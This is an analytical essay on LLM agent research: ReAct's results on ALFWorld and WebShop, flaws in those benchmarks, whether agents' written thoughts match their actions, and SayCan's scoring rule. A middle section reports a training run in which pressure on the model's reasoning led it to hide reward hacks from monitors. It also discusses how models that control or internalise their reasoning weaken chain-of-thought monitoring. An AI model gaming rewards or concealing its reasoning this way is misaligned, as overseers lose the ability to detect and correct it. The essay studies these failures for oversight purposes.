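*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) pairs household tasks from a visual simulator with matching text games. There are six types of task: put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a lamp, or clean, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere. The agent reads a list of the furniture, moves around with commands such as "go to coffeetable 1", and sees what is in a place only when it arrives or opens a door. There are 3,553 training games. ReAct was tested on another 134 "unseen" games, which take place in rooms that do not appear in training.

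To see how much the choice of examples matters, Yao and colleagues made six prompts for each task type, one for each ordered pair of their three solved games. The best set of ReAct prompts completed 71% of the 134 test games, the average was 57% and the worst completed 48%, so the choice and order of examples changed the result by up to about 31 games. The best acting-only set completed 45%.

The comparison with acting alone is still convincing, because ReAct did better with all six sets, by 33% to 90% in relative terms. Without thoughts, agents lost their place in the task. In one game, the agent went to a sink that held no pepper shaker and kept trying to use one there.

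### Where the 34 points come from

The other baseline was BUTLER, the agent that Shridhar and colleagues built alongside the game. BUTLER learned by imitating an expert program, with about 100,000 demonstrations per task type according to Yao and colleagues. The best of its eight training runs completed 37% of the unseen games. The headline gain of 34 points compares that run with the best of six ReAct prompt sets, which completed 71%. ReAct's average was 57%, 20 points above BUTLER's best run.

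Even that overstates ReAct's lead, because the two agents had different jobs. The example games in ReAct's prompt always matched the task's type, one of six, so the model could copy the order of steps without working out what kind of task it faced. A person giving orders to a household robot would not first tell it the type of each request.

Shridhar and colleagues also trained a separate version of BUTLER for each task type, which is closer to ReAct's situation. In the text version of the unseen games, these specialists completed between 39% (examining an object under a lamp) and 91% (cooling an object). They averaged 68%, weighted by the number of games of each type. ReAct's best scores for each type, weighted the same way, average 76%, about 8 points higher. Both averages are inflated because the researchers picked the best version after seeing the test results.

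The main table omits a much stronger competitor. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Butlers*, Micheli and Fleuret (2021) trained the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on one demonstration for each of the 3,553 training games. It completed 95% of the unseen games without writing any thoughts. Yao and colleagues mention this result in a footnote and say they left it out because the model had trained on all task types together.

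That is a weak reason, because handling all six types with one model appears to be harder. The version of BUTLER trained on all of them completed only 35% of the unseen games in text, about half of what the specialists managed. A better defense would be that a trained model is not a fair rival to ReAct, which needs only 18 solved games in total and no training, but that objection would also apply to BUTLER.

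Micheli and Fleuret also trained GPT-2 on only 42 demonstrations, and it completed 40% of the unseen games. After it practiced in the training games and learned from its own successes, it completed 60%, slightly above ReAct's average. ReAct used PaLM, which is more than 1,500 times larger than their GPT-2 model.

However, the fully trained GPT-2's success rate fell from 95% to 57% when instructions written by people replaced the game's standard phrasing. PaLM, which was trained on far more text, might cope better with unusual wording, but the ReAct experiments did not test this.

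The ALFWorld result supports a narrower claim than the abstract makes. Written thoughts greatly improved a prompted PaLM, and two worked games in a prompt could replace a lot of training, but ReAct was not close to being the best agent for the game.

Success in the game is also weak evidence that an agent could do the same tasks in a physical household. "Heat" is a single command in text, while a robot would have to open the microwave, put the object in and start it. Shridhar and colleagues measured the difference by moving BUTLER from text into the visual simulator, where it had to recognize objects in images and carry out each movement, though it still couldn't drop or spill anything. Its success on unseen tasks dropped from 35% to 10%. Giving it perfect object recognition and instant movement between places raised that only to 26%.

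### Shopping with one example

WebShop is a simulated shop with 1.18 million real Amazon products and 12,000 instructions written by people. A customer might want a nightstand with drawers and a nickel finish for less than $140. The agent searches, opens product pages, chooses options such as color and size, and buys a product. Its score is the share of requested features that the purchase has, and it succeeds only if the purchase meets every requirement.

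| Agent (500 test instructions) | Average score | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | 59.9 | 29.1 |
| Imitation plus reinforcement learning | 62.4 | 28.7 |
| Acting alone, one example | 62.3 | 30.1 |
| ReAct, one example | 66.6 | 40.0 |
| Human experts | 82.1 | 59.6 |

The imitation agent was trained on 1,012 human shopping sessions, and the reinforcement learning agent on a further 10,587 instructions. PaLM matched both when its prompt included just one example, without thoughts. Adding thoughts raised its success rate by 10 points, or about 50 more correct purchases out of 500, which is well beyond what chance would explain.

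Thoughts raised the average score by only 4 points, less than half as much as they raised the rate of complete successes. Apparently they helped mostly with the last requirement or two. In one example, the customer wants a space-saving ottoman bench for the living room. The agent notes in a thought that the product comes in a suitable size and in blue, and decides to buy it. Human experts still had a complete success rate almost 20 points higher. They looked at many more products and reworded their searches more often.

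This comparison has fewer problems than the ALFWorld one. The single example could not match every kind of request, and Yao and colleagues did not pick the best of several prompts for the main result.

### The same benchmarks in 2026

Researchers still use these benchmarks, and trained agents now score far higher than ReAct. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 by reinforcement learning, and it succeeded on 96.1% of ALFWorld tasks and 82.6% of WebShop tasks. Without this training, the same model reached 31.2% and 19.5% with ReAct prompting. In *Multi²*, Park and Kwon (2026) found that models with 3 to 8 billion parameters completed only about 4% to 7% of ALFWorld games with ReAct prompting.

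Some newer models do well in ALFWorld with prompting alone, but others do surprisingly poorly. In *SGG-ReflAct*, Jung and Jung (2026) ran GPT-4o on the 134 unseen games. It completed 80.6% with ReAct and 78.4% without any thoughts, a difference of three games. In *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026), the much newer GPT-5.4-mini completed only 38.8% with ReAct.

GPT-5.4-mini's 38.8% success rate varied oddly by type of game. It solved 23 of the 24 games about putting one object somewhere, but none of the 31 cleaning games and none of the 18 lamp games, even with five attempts at each. It also solved most of the heating games, so it could clearly plan a task with several steps. Most likely a particular command or a detail of the prompt caused the failures. *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) reports a milder version of the pattern for six other models, which scored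 between 39% and 64% and did worst overall when they had to clean, heat or cool something first.

The program around the model can matter more than the model. In *HarnessX* (2026), the Darwin Agent Team had one AI system repeatedly read the records of another system's attempts and rewrite that system's prompts, tools and control program. The table compares their results for the small model Qwen3.5-9B with other runs, though the test conditions differ somewhat from row to row.

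| Model | How the agent worked | ALFWorld success (%) | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompting, figure from earlier work | 48.0 | Du and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 80.6 | Jung and Jung |
| GPT-4o | A plan, with reflection on the current subgoal | 90.3 | Jung and Jung |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct, one attempt | 14.9 | *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Fixed scaffold, two attempts | 53.0 | *HarnessX* |
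| Qwen3.5-9B | Scaffold tuned on the same games, two attempts | 97.0 | *HarnessX* |

A low ALFWorld score, then, may reflect a bad fit between model and scaffold, and a high score also means less than it seems. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) describes a short script that solves all 134 unseen games without a language model. The script ranks places by how often they held the wanted kind of object in the training games and visits them in that order, checking only whether the object is there. Once it has the object, it runs a fixed sequence for that type of task, such as take, clean and place. It needs 9.7 steps on average. The expert program that comes with ALFWorld solves only 90.3% of the games, even though it has access to hidden information about them.

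This also changes how to interpret ReAct's 2022 score. The script needs a likely place to look and a sequence of steps for the task type. ReAct had both, because PaLM had learned in training where people keep apples and pans, and the matched exemplars contained the sequence.

Chen and Chen then tested whether trained agents use the observations the game reports. Many agents now receive a list of permitted actions with each observation. This list can reveal where objects are, because "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" appears only if the bowl is there. The strongest agent they tested, a trained version of Qwen2.5-7B, solved 91.8% of the unseen games normally and 74.6% with every observation blanked out. When the researchers also added false "take" actions to the list, it solved 23.9%. The agent did need information from the game, but it could get most of it from the list, which would not exist in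 a real kitchen.

ALFWorld can still identify agents that cannot follow a routine or write valid commands, but among agents that score above 90%, it no longer shows which one attends more closely to its surroundings.

Agents have more room to improve on WebShop. In *HarnessX*, with two attempts per task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 60% of 100 shopping tasks, GPT-5.4 on 55% and Qwen3.5-9B on 36%. Tuning the scaffold on those same tasks raised their success rates to 76%, 73% and 49%, but the small model stayed well behind. Du and colleagues trained a specialist agent that reached 82.6%, above the 59.6% that human experts achieved in 2022.

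Comparisons with the 2022 scores are loose, however. According to *Repairs for Whom?* (2026), the original WebShop code draws prices and price limits at random each time it starts, so two teams face the same test only if they use the same random numbers. That study also used a smaller version that the code supports, with 100,000 products instead of 1.18 million. A training prompt in *ARLArena* (2026) lists the permitted actions at every step, as in ALFWorld. WebShop also grades only the purchase, so an agent that buys the right lamp after a careless search gets full marks. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) notes that the benchmark has no standard labels for whether individual actions were correct.

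Researchers now also use HotpotQA to train agents. In *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents answer its questions using a search tool that finds relevant passages by meaning, which is much better than ReAct's lookup by page title. They have up to five turns and get partial credit for partly matching answers, which reduces the exact-match problem.

Old public question sets also become weaker tests once agents can search the open web. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes agents whose searches turn up pages about the benchmark, the source passage behind a question, or the answer. ReAct's agent could read only Wikipedia, which limited this risk. For FEVER, BART's score without any lookup had already shown in 2020 that label accuracy is a poor measure of whether a system checks facts.

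Newer benchmarks leave agents more room to improve. In *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), which covers professional work in many fields, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 average roughly 55% to 85% in their best domains, such as computational mathematics, and below 25% in education. On that benchmark, the choice of model explains about three times as much of the variation in scores as the choice of scaffold, at least among well-built systems. In ALFWorld, by contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B scored within three points of one another after the scaffold was tuned.

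## Do the written thoughts drive what the agent does?

PaLM did better with ReAct than by acting alone on all six ALFWorld prompt sets. When Jung and Jung tested GPT-4o in 2026, writing thoughts won it three more games out of 134. Thoughts may help a stronger model less, or they may never have worked quite as ReAct's designers supposed.

Yao and colleagues make three claims for ReAct, each of which could be true or false independently of the others. The first is that an agent succeeds more often when it writes down its thoughts. The second is that the thoughts need to come between the actions, so that each can respond to the latest result. The third is that the thoughts show a reader why the agent acted as it did. A higher success rate is poor evidence for the third claim, because a thought could improve the next action and still leave out the real reason for it.

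### Rewriting the example games

Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models*, tested the claims about success and timing by changing only the solved games in the prompt of ReAct's published ALFWorld program. GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Instruct played the 134 unseen games, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which cost more to run, played 60, ten of each type. The experiments date from April and May 2024, so these models are now old.

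Six of the changes concern the thoughts. To test whether their timing matters, the researchers combined all the thoughts in an example game into one long thought before the first action. In the game about the apple and the side table, the model first reads that apples are usually in fridges or on tables, that it can check these places one by one, and that once it finds an apple it should take it and put it on the side table. A second version also replaces the names with "the object" and "the desired location".

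One experiment tests whether the content of the thoughts matters by replacing every thought with the same stock sentence about taking a deep breath and working step by step. This sentence is called a placebo because it contains no information about the task. Another version keeps the real thoughts but reverses the steps inside them, so that taking the apple comes before finding it.

The remaining two versions insert a pair of failed actions. In the apple game, for example, the player tries to put down an apple it has not picked up, and the game responds that nothing happens. One version adds a thought after each failure to explain it. The other has no thoughts in the example the researchers print.

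| Thoughts in the example games | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between actions, as in ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| All at the start | 46.6 | 61.9 | 43.3 | 50 |
| All at the start, without names | 41 | 50.7 | 33.3 | 46.6 |
| Placebo | 30 | 41 | 36.6 | 30 |
| Steps reversed | 28.3 | 42.5 | 30 | 50 |
| None, with two failed actions | 43.3 | 47 | 50 | 53.3 |
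| Only explanations of two failed actions | 41.6 | 44.7 | 36.6 | 30 |

Many of these differences are too small to interpret. If two prompts each get $n$ games and succeed at a rate near $p$, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p = 0.5$ that is 12 percentage points for 134 games and 18 for 60 games. Several of GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores, including 46.6%, match a whole number of games out of 60 but not out of 134, so some of its tests may have used the smaller set too.

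### Do the thoughts have to come between the actions?

In this game, the written thoughts apparently don't drive what the agent does. All three GPT models did better when the thoughts came first, by 17 to 20 points, which is more than chance would explain. GPT-4 went from 14 games won to 26. Claude won four fewer games, a difference well within chance.

Planning ahead is easy in ALFWorld, though. Chen and Chen's script showed that a fixed routine is enough to win. A plan made at the start doesn't become outdated, because the agent does the same thing with the apple whether it finds it in the garbage can or the fridge. Factual questions are harder to plan for. In the exemplar about Milhouse's name, nobody could have written the second thought before reading the paragraph that the first search returned.

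The result is therefore evidence that agents don't always need to interleave thoughts with actions, and it comes from a benchmark that ReAct's designers chose. It does not show that an agent can do without interleaved thoughts when it has to work out its next step from what it has just read.

The GPT models may also have improved because writing a thought in the middle of a game had disrupted the command format. After GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a thought, its next action was invalid 80% of the time. If so, moving the thoughts to the start would help whatever they contained. This can't fully explain the improvement, since the version with explanations also has thoughts in mid-game and GPT-3.5-Turbo did well with it.

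### Does it matter what the thoughts contain?

The placebo made no clear difference to any GPT model. GPT-4 won eight more games with it, and the two GPT-3.5 models' scores changed by less than four points. Verma and colleagues conclude that the content of the thoughts contributes little. They also cite the reversed steps, which made little difference to any model. But the reversed thoughts contain the same information as the originals, so even an agent that paid close attention to them should have been unaffected.

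Claude's results are harder to fit into their account. It won 34 of 60 games with ReAct's thoughts and only 18 with the placebo. The two versions with failed actions make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the thoughts. Claude won 32 games when the examples had no thoughts and 18 when they had explanations of the failures, so it was not ignoring the thoughts.

The thoughts in the examples therefore did affect what Claude did, but the scores don't show much benefit from good ones. Claude won only two more games with ReAct's own thoughts than with none. Thoughts that offered no plan seem to have made it do worse.

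The version without thoughts is the study's nearest equivalent to acting alone, and every model did at least about as well with it as with ReAct. That conflicts with the result for PaLM, which did much better with thoughts than without. The failed actions in this version's examples may partly explain the conflict. An example in which the player makes a mistake and carries on could teach a model to carry on after its own mistakes, and PaLM's acting-only examples were ordinary successful games. Separating the effect of removing thoughts from the effect of adding failed actions would require a run that only removes the thoughts.

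The low baselines are another reason for caution. The older GPT-3 had done far better with ReAct in Yao's own tests, and GPT-4 is unlikely to be so much worse at household chores. The newer chat models were probably a poor match for a prompt written for models that continue a text. Claude scored zero with the original prompt, so the researchers added an instruction to give one action at a time, be concise and provide nothing extra. When they gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the same instruction, its success rate fell to 1%.

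Only Claude's prompt contained this instruction, which could easily discourage thoughts. The researchers also did not examine in detail what the models wrote during play. A model shown placebo thoughts may have copied them or written useful ones of its own, and the success rates don't show which.

### How much the agent copies

The other changes leave the thoughts alone and make the example games less like the task. These produced the study's most dramatic figures.

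| Example games in the prompt | GPT-3.5-Turbo (%) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (%) | GPT-4 (%) | Claude 3 Opus (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of the same type as the task, as in ReAct | 27.6 | 44.7 | 23.3 | 56.6 |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 60 |
| Both of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 6.6 |
| One of each of the six types | 32 | Prompt too long | 23.3 | 50 |
| Object names replaced by synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 50 |
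| Different goal location, with pointless repeated actions | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible route to the object | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 43.3 |

When both examples came from a different type of task, every model's success rate fell to almost zero. Verma and colleagues call this a key result. They think a model that reasoned would apply what it had read to the new task, because all the tasks are set in the same household and share most of their actions.

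The test was harsher than it sounds because the prompt doesn't list the game's commands, so the examples are the model's only guide to what the game accepts. Heating tasks came with examples of putting something down, which never use the heat command, and lamp tasks came with examples of cleaning, which never switch on a lamp. In five of the six pairings, the model had to guess the wording of at least one command it needed, so even a person who reasoned perfectly about the task could have failed.

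Two smaller experiments with GPT-3.5-Instruct avoid this problem. In one, the examples showed how to put one object somewhere, and the task was to put two there, which needs the same commands twice. Success fell from 52% to 9%. In the other, the examples showed how to heat an object and then put it down, and the task left out the heating. Success fell from 18% to zero. These results are better evidence of copying than the figures in the table, because the model had seen every command it needed and still usually failed when it had to repeat a routine or omit a step.

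Using synonyms should have been a milder change. In the examples, "cabinet" became "cupboard" and "fridge" became "refrigerator", while the new game kept its usual words. GPT-3.5-Turbo's success rate fell from 27.6% to 1.6%, but GPT-3.5-Instruct's rose three points and Claude solved four fewer games.

The collapse probably has more to do with garbled words than with synonyms. The researchers replaced words automatically, without checking whether the letters formed part of a longer word. Replacing "pen" with "ballpointpen" turned the command "open" into "oballpointpen", and "potato" became "saucepanato". The examples given to GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore showed the player opening a refrigerator with a command that doesn't exist. It is perhaps more surprising that two of the other models performed so well.

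A single matching example was enough for GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude, and adding examples of all the other types did no clear harm. The researchers put the matching example last because that worked best. GPT-4's score more than doubled when the player in the examples went straight to the object, which suggests that even the player's luck in searching could affect the result.

The evidence that these models imitated similar examples is strong, but it doesn't show that this similarity, rather than the thoughts, is the true source of ReAct's performance, as Verma and colleagues claim. In the original comparison on PaLM, the agents with and without thoughts read the same matched games, so similarity cannot explain why the agent with thoughts did better. The reliance on similar examples also isn't specific to ReAct's format. With all the thoughts at the start, GPT-3.5-Turbo still fell from 46.6%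 to 10.4% when both examples were of the wrong type.

An agent prompted in this way seems to have needed a matching example to do almost anything, and thoughts then seem to have helped some models, such as PaLM, but not others. The dependence on examples matters less for current agents, which learned to use tools in training.

### Thoughts that a person can read and change

The claim about explanation needs different evidence. Yao and colleagues write that ReAct's record lets people inspect the agent's reasoning and tell whether each fact came from the model or the environment. People can also correct the agent in the middle of a task by editing its thoughts. In their demonstration, an ALFWorld run failed because of a false thought. After a person edited two of the agent's thoughts, the agent completed the task.

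Editing an agent's thoughts can test whether they influence its actions, as well as control what it does. Researchers call a written explanation faithful if it describes what determined the model's behavior. If changing a thought changes the next action, the thought had some influence, but a sensible action alongside a plausible thought doesn't prove that the thought influenced it. Verma and colleagues edited the thoughts in the examples, which tests what the model learns from the prompt. Editing a thought that the model has just written tests more directly whether it acts on that thought.

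One successful demonstration shows that an edited thought can steer an agent, but not how often unedited thoughts do so or whether they include everything that affected its actions. Users also have less opportunity to edit thoughts than they once did. Codex, for example, encrypts its full reasoning, so users can't edit it.

Verma and colleagues report one sign that an agent's actions do not always match its thoughts. The next action was invalid after 40% of the thoughts written by GPT-3.5-Instruct and 90% of those written by the small model Claude 3 Haiku. But an action can be invalid because the model misremembered a command while trying to do what it had just written. Haiku could not produce properly formed actions in any of the games, even with extra instructions, so its 90% is better evidence of trouble with the format than of a mismatch between thoughts and actions.

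### Knowing the right button and pressing another

A cleaner test would use actions that are always easy to express. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's open model Gemma 2 a row of colored buttons that produced random rewards, higher on average for some buttons than for others. The model had 50 presses to collect as much reward as it could, so it had to divide them between buttons that had produced high rewards and buttons it had rarely or never pressed.

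A standard method called upper confidence bound, or UCB, solves this by giving each button a score. A common version is

$$\text{UCB}_a = \bar{r}_a + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{N_a}},$$

where $\bar{r}_a$ is the average reward from button $a$ so far, $N_a$ is the number of times the player has pressed it, and $t$ counts all presses. The second term is a bonus for buttons with few presses, and a button with none goes to the top of the list. The player always presses the button with the highest score.

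The researchers asked the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to write out this method, compute the scores and act on them. In 87% of cases its written calculation identified the right button. Yet even then it pressed that button only 21% of the time. In 58% of cases it chose the best button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives 64% for this greedy choice, and the difference may come from how the percentages were calculated.)

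Schmied and colleagues count a choice as greedy only when the correct button was one the model had never pressed. In these cases, the model wrote that an untried button had the highest score, then pressed one it had already tried. They call this the knowing-doing gap. Someone who read only the reasoning would have predicted the wrong action most of the time.

The same experiments show that written reasoning made the agent explore more, although the agent often did not follow the reasoning to its conclusion. With ten buttons and no reasoning, Gemma 2 tried about a quarter of them, whatever the model's size. When it reasoned first, the smallest version tried 40% and the two larger ones 65%.

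Gemma 2 was not trained to reason the way current models are, and training does seem to help. Schmied and colleagues had smaller versions write out their reasoning, then rewarded them for good results. They report that this narrowed the gap, but give no figure. Without written reasoning, the same training barely brought the smallest version to the level it had reached with written reasoning before training. This suggests that the reasoning helped during training, at least in this simple game.

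### Plans that the agent leaves behind

Models trained to reason still depart from what they write. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, Jha, Arora and colleagues (2026) had agents diagnose failures in computer systems from recorded alerts, logs and measurements. Their ReAct agent ran on Codex and had instructions to form hypotheses, plan how to check each one and work through a fixed series of phases. Agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 abandoned their stated plans in over half of cases.

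The researchers don't explain how they decided that an agent had abandoned a plan, so the exact rate deserves little weight. The three reasons they give for abandoned plans are more informative. Sometimes new evidence made the remaining steps pointless, but the agent didn't update the written plan. Sometimes the agent lost track of earlier steps as its context grew. Sometimes it settled on a cause too early and skipped the remaining checks.

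Whether an agent sensibly drops an outdated step or mistakenly forgets a step or stops early, someone reading the record can no longer rely on the written plan to describe what the agent is doing. Jha and colleagues conclude that this undermines auditing. They also list mismatches between reasoning and action among the most common failures in the three models they compared.

In another experiment, the researchers moved control of the plan from the language model to an ordinary program. The program chose which part of the computer system to examine next and kept track of the conclusions, while the model judged one part at a time. If new evidence changed one judgment, the program had the model reconsider the neighboring parts. The researchers then gave a ReAct agent the same procedure as written instructions, without the program to enforce it.

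Each of 35 incidents was run three times, and a root cause counted only if the agent found it in most of the runs. GPT-5.1 found 88.6% of the causes when the program was in charge and 2.9% when it had to follow the written procedure by itself. An ordinary ReAct agent with the same model found 11.4%, so the written procedure apparently lowered the agent's performance. A plan in the context can influence what a model does next, but it doesn't force the model to carry it out.

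Earlier text can also have too much influence. When the researchers changed only the order of the investigation, to follow the path from symptoms to cause, the share of consistently correct diagnoses rose by 14% to 70%. They attribute the difference to mistaken beliefs that the agents formed early and kept despite later evidence. In a ReAct-style record, the model rereads a mistaken thought at every later step.

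### What happened when training put pressure on the reasoning

The gaps described so far arose without anyone encouraging them, but training can also create one. A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in the grading to score well without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that only returns the answers a test expects. If the model plans this openly in its thoughts, an obvious response is to penalize those thoughts.

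Google has estimated the effects that training directly on a model's written reasoning can have. The estimates appear in a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. Google analyzed a small existing run that had used this kind of training and was not part of any production model.

During training, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. Over the same period, the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

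If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, the number of silent hacks roughly quadrupled, since 1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 is about 4.1. Anyone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the thoughts were no longer visible to the training process. The model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. This supports the explanation that pressure on the thoughts, rather than training in general, stopped the model from mentioning its hacks in the other run.

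### Why monitors still read the thoughts

The model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its hacks at the start of that run and still mentioned almost two thirds at the end. A monitor that read the thoughts would have missed some hacks at both points, but caught many that might be hard to recognize from the finished solution alone.

An agent's written thoughts can more easily justify raising an alarm than trusting the agent. If an agent writes that it will special-case the tests and then does so, a reader has learned something important and can check it against the code. A reader learns much less from thoughts that look innocent.

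The value of the written thoughts also depends on the task. When a model has to write out its working to get the answer, as with Hanna and Corrado's sums, it can't easily leave out the important steps, so harmful plans that take a lot of reasoning should be easier to spot. But deleting an inconvenient test takes hardly any reasoning, and the agent could do it without mentioning it.

Thoughts also help people find out why an agent failed, even if they give an incomplete account. Yao and colleagues could separate reasoning errors from useless searches in ReAct's wrong answers because the record contained thoughts, queries and results. With only the actions, they would often have had to guess whether the agent had misread a page or never understood the question. The results are as important as the thoughts for this, because they let a reader check the agent's claims against what it had seen.

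Some developments could make monitoring less useful. Cheng points to a test called CoTControl, which measures how well a model can control its written reasoning. According to Cheng, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model, but nobody knew this when Google released it because the test didn't exist yet. If a model can control its written reasoning, there is one less reason to assume that it couldn't hide something, though this doesn't mean that it does.

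Models may also do more of their reasoning outside the text. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra would use recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of written thoughts. The more an agent reasons this way, the less a monitor can learn from its written thoughts, and the more the monitor has to rely on the record of actions and observations.

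## How does SayCan choose a robot's next step?

SayCan gives every skill on the robot's list two numbers, multiplies them, and has the robot carry out the skill with the largest product. The numbers determine the choice, so anyone who can see them knows why the robot chose, for example, to look for a sponge. A ReAct thought, by contrast, may have little to do with the action that follows it. It is less clear that SayCan's numbers measure what the theory assumes, since one is a probability of text and the researchers set much of the other by hand.

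### Deriving the rule

Let $i$ be the user's instruction, $s$ the current state of the robot and the kitchen, and $\ell$ the text label of a skill. The language model gives $p(\ell \mid i)$, the probability of that label as the next step in an answer to the instruction. The affordance score is $p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)$, the chance that the robot would complete the skill from state $s$. The robot needs a third quantity, the chance that trying the skill would move the task forward.

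An attempt either succeeds or fails, so this chance has two parts:

$$p(\text{progress}) = p(\text{progress} \mid \text{success})\,p(\text{success}) + p(\text{progress} \mid \text{failure})\,p(\text{failure}).$$

Ahn and colleagues make two assumptions. A skill that fails makes no progress, which removes the second part. A skill that succeeds makes progress with probability $p(\ell \mid i)$, so the model's probability for the label also serves as the chance that it is the right skill. That leaves

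$$p(\text{progress} \mid i, s, \ell) \propto p(\text{success} \mid s, \ell)\; p(\ell \mid i).$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". If all the language scores are too low by the same factor, the same skill still ranks highest.

The derivation also relies on an unlisted assumption that $p(\ell \mid i)$ does not depend on the state $s$. The state is absent because the language model receives no camera image, so the model gives "pick up the apple" the same score whether or not there is an apple in the kitchen. All of the system's information about the room therefore has to come from the affordance score.

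In outline, the program does this:

```
steps = empty list
repeat:
    for each skill label L:
        say   = model's probability of L, given the instruction and steps
        can   = estimated chance that L would succeed from the current state
        score = say × can
    best = label with the highest score
    if best is "done": stop
    run the skill called best on the robot
    add best to steps
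```

SayCan advances the plan by adding the chosen label to the prompt. Once the prompt reads "I would: 1. find an apple, 2.", picking up the apple is a much more natural continuation than finding one. The robot also has a new camera image by then, so both factors can change between steps.

### An apple out of view

The numbers in this example are invented, apart from the constants that turn raw values into affordance scores. A user says "bring me an apple" while the robot is five meters from the apple and cannot see it.

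| Skill | Language model | Affordance score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up the apple | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find an apple | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

The language model scores picking up the apple higher than going to find it. But the camera image shows no apple, so the value function gives picking it up only 0.23, which SayCan rescales to 0.10. Driving to the apple is easy and scores 0.95, so the robot goes to find it.

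When the robot arrives, the apple is in view and the value function for picking returns 0.47, which converts to 0.90. Even with the same language model scores, picking would now have a product of 0.45 and finding at most 0.40. The language model would also favor picking more strongly, because the prompt now lists finding as done.

Ahn and colleagues give a real example of this. The language model rated picking up the sponge as the best step, but the robot could not do it from where it was, so the affordance scores shifted the choice to "find a sponge".

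The choice between skills depends on the ratio between their scores. In the example, the language model gives picking a score of 0.50 and finding a score of 0.40, a ratio of 1.25 to 1. SayCan therefore chooses finding only if its affordance score is more than 1.25 times the affordance score for picking. A skill that the language model scores a hundred times higher than its rivals would lose only if its affordance score were close to zero.

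### Nine steps to a drink and a snack

Google Research's interactive demonstration *PaLM-SayCan* shows the scores for the top five options at each step of several real tasks. In one task, a user who has just worked out asks for a drink and a snack to recover.

| Step | Chosen skill | Next best skill | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find a water | Find an apple | 0.19 |
| 2 | Pick up the water | Find an apple | 0.00 |
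| 3 | Bring it to you | Find an apple | 0.06 |
| 4 | Put down the water | Find an apple | 0.01 |
| 5 | Find an apple | Find an energy bar | 0.00 |
| 6 | Pick up the apple | Bring it to you | 0.00 |
| 7 | Bring it to you | Put down the apple | 0.00 |
| 8 | Put down the apple | Put down the water | 0.00 |
| 9 | Done | Find an apple | 0.00 |

The chosen skill scores 1.00 every time. The scores can't be probabilities, since the top two at step 1 add up to 1.19. The page apparently divides each score by the highest one, so a score of 1.00 means only that the skill ranked first. Its estimated chance of success could still have been low.

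The apple repeatedly ranks second during the first four steps, which makes sense because the robot still has to fetch it. The robot could just as well have started with the apple. After step 1, the top choice leads by a wide margin, so modest errors in either factor would not have changed the plan.

The demonstration uses a version of SayCan with chain-of-thought prompting. Before any scoring, the language model writes that the user has asked for a drink and a snack and that it will bring a water bottle and an apple. This text goes into the prompt, and because it names both objects, it probably explains part of the wide margins. The text influences the language scores, but the program still computes them and multiplies them by the affordance scores.

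### How the robot learned to move

Each SayCan skill has a label, a policy that moves the robot, and an affordance score. The policy for picking things up was trained by behavioral cloning, in which a neural network learns to reproduce what a person did in the same situation. Operators wearing virtual reality headsets guided the robot's hand with handheld controllers and could drive its base with a joystick. They recorded 68,000 demonstrations on 10 robots over 11 months.

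Ahn and colleagues also collected 276,000 episodes by running earlier versions of the policies without an operator, and kept the 12,000 that succeeded, about 4%. Three people watched a video of each episode alongside its instruction, and the episode counted as a success if two of them agreed that it had succeeded. The raters could also mark an episode as unsafe because the robot hit something, undesirable because it disturbed other objects, or infeasible because the skill was impossible or already complete. The researchers left these episodes out of the training data.

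One network handles many skills. It receives the camera image and the skill's label, which a language model separate from the planner has converted into a vector of numbers. It then outputs small movements of the arm, gripper and base until it outputs a command to stop. PaLM, the planner, does not control the joints, so replacing it with a better planner requires no new demonstrations.

The project had 551 skills in seven families, but the main experiments used only those that worked well and fitted into longer tasks. The researchers left out knocking objects over because it was not useful for fetching drinks. Opening drawers was useful but too unreliable, so they tested it only separately.

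### How the robot learned what it could do

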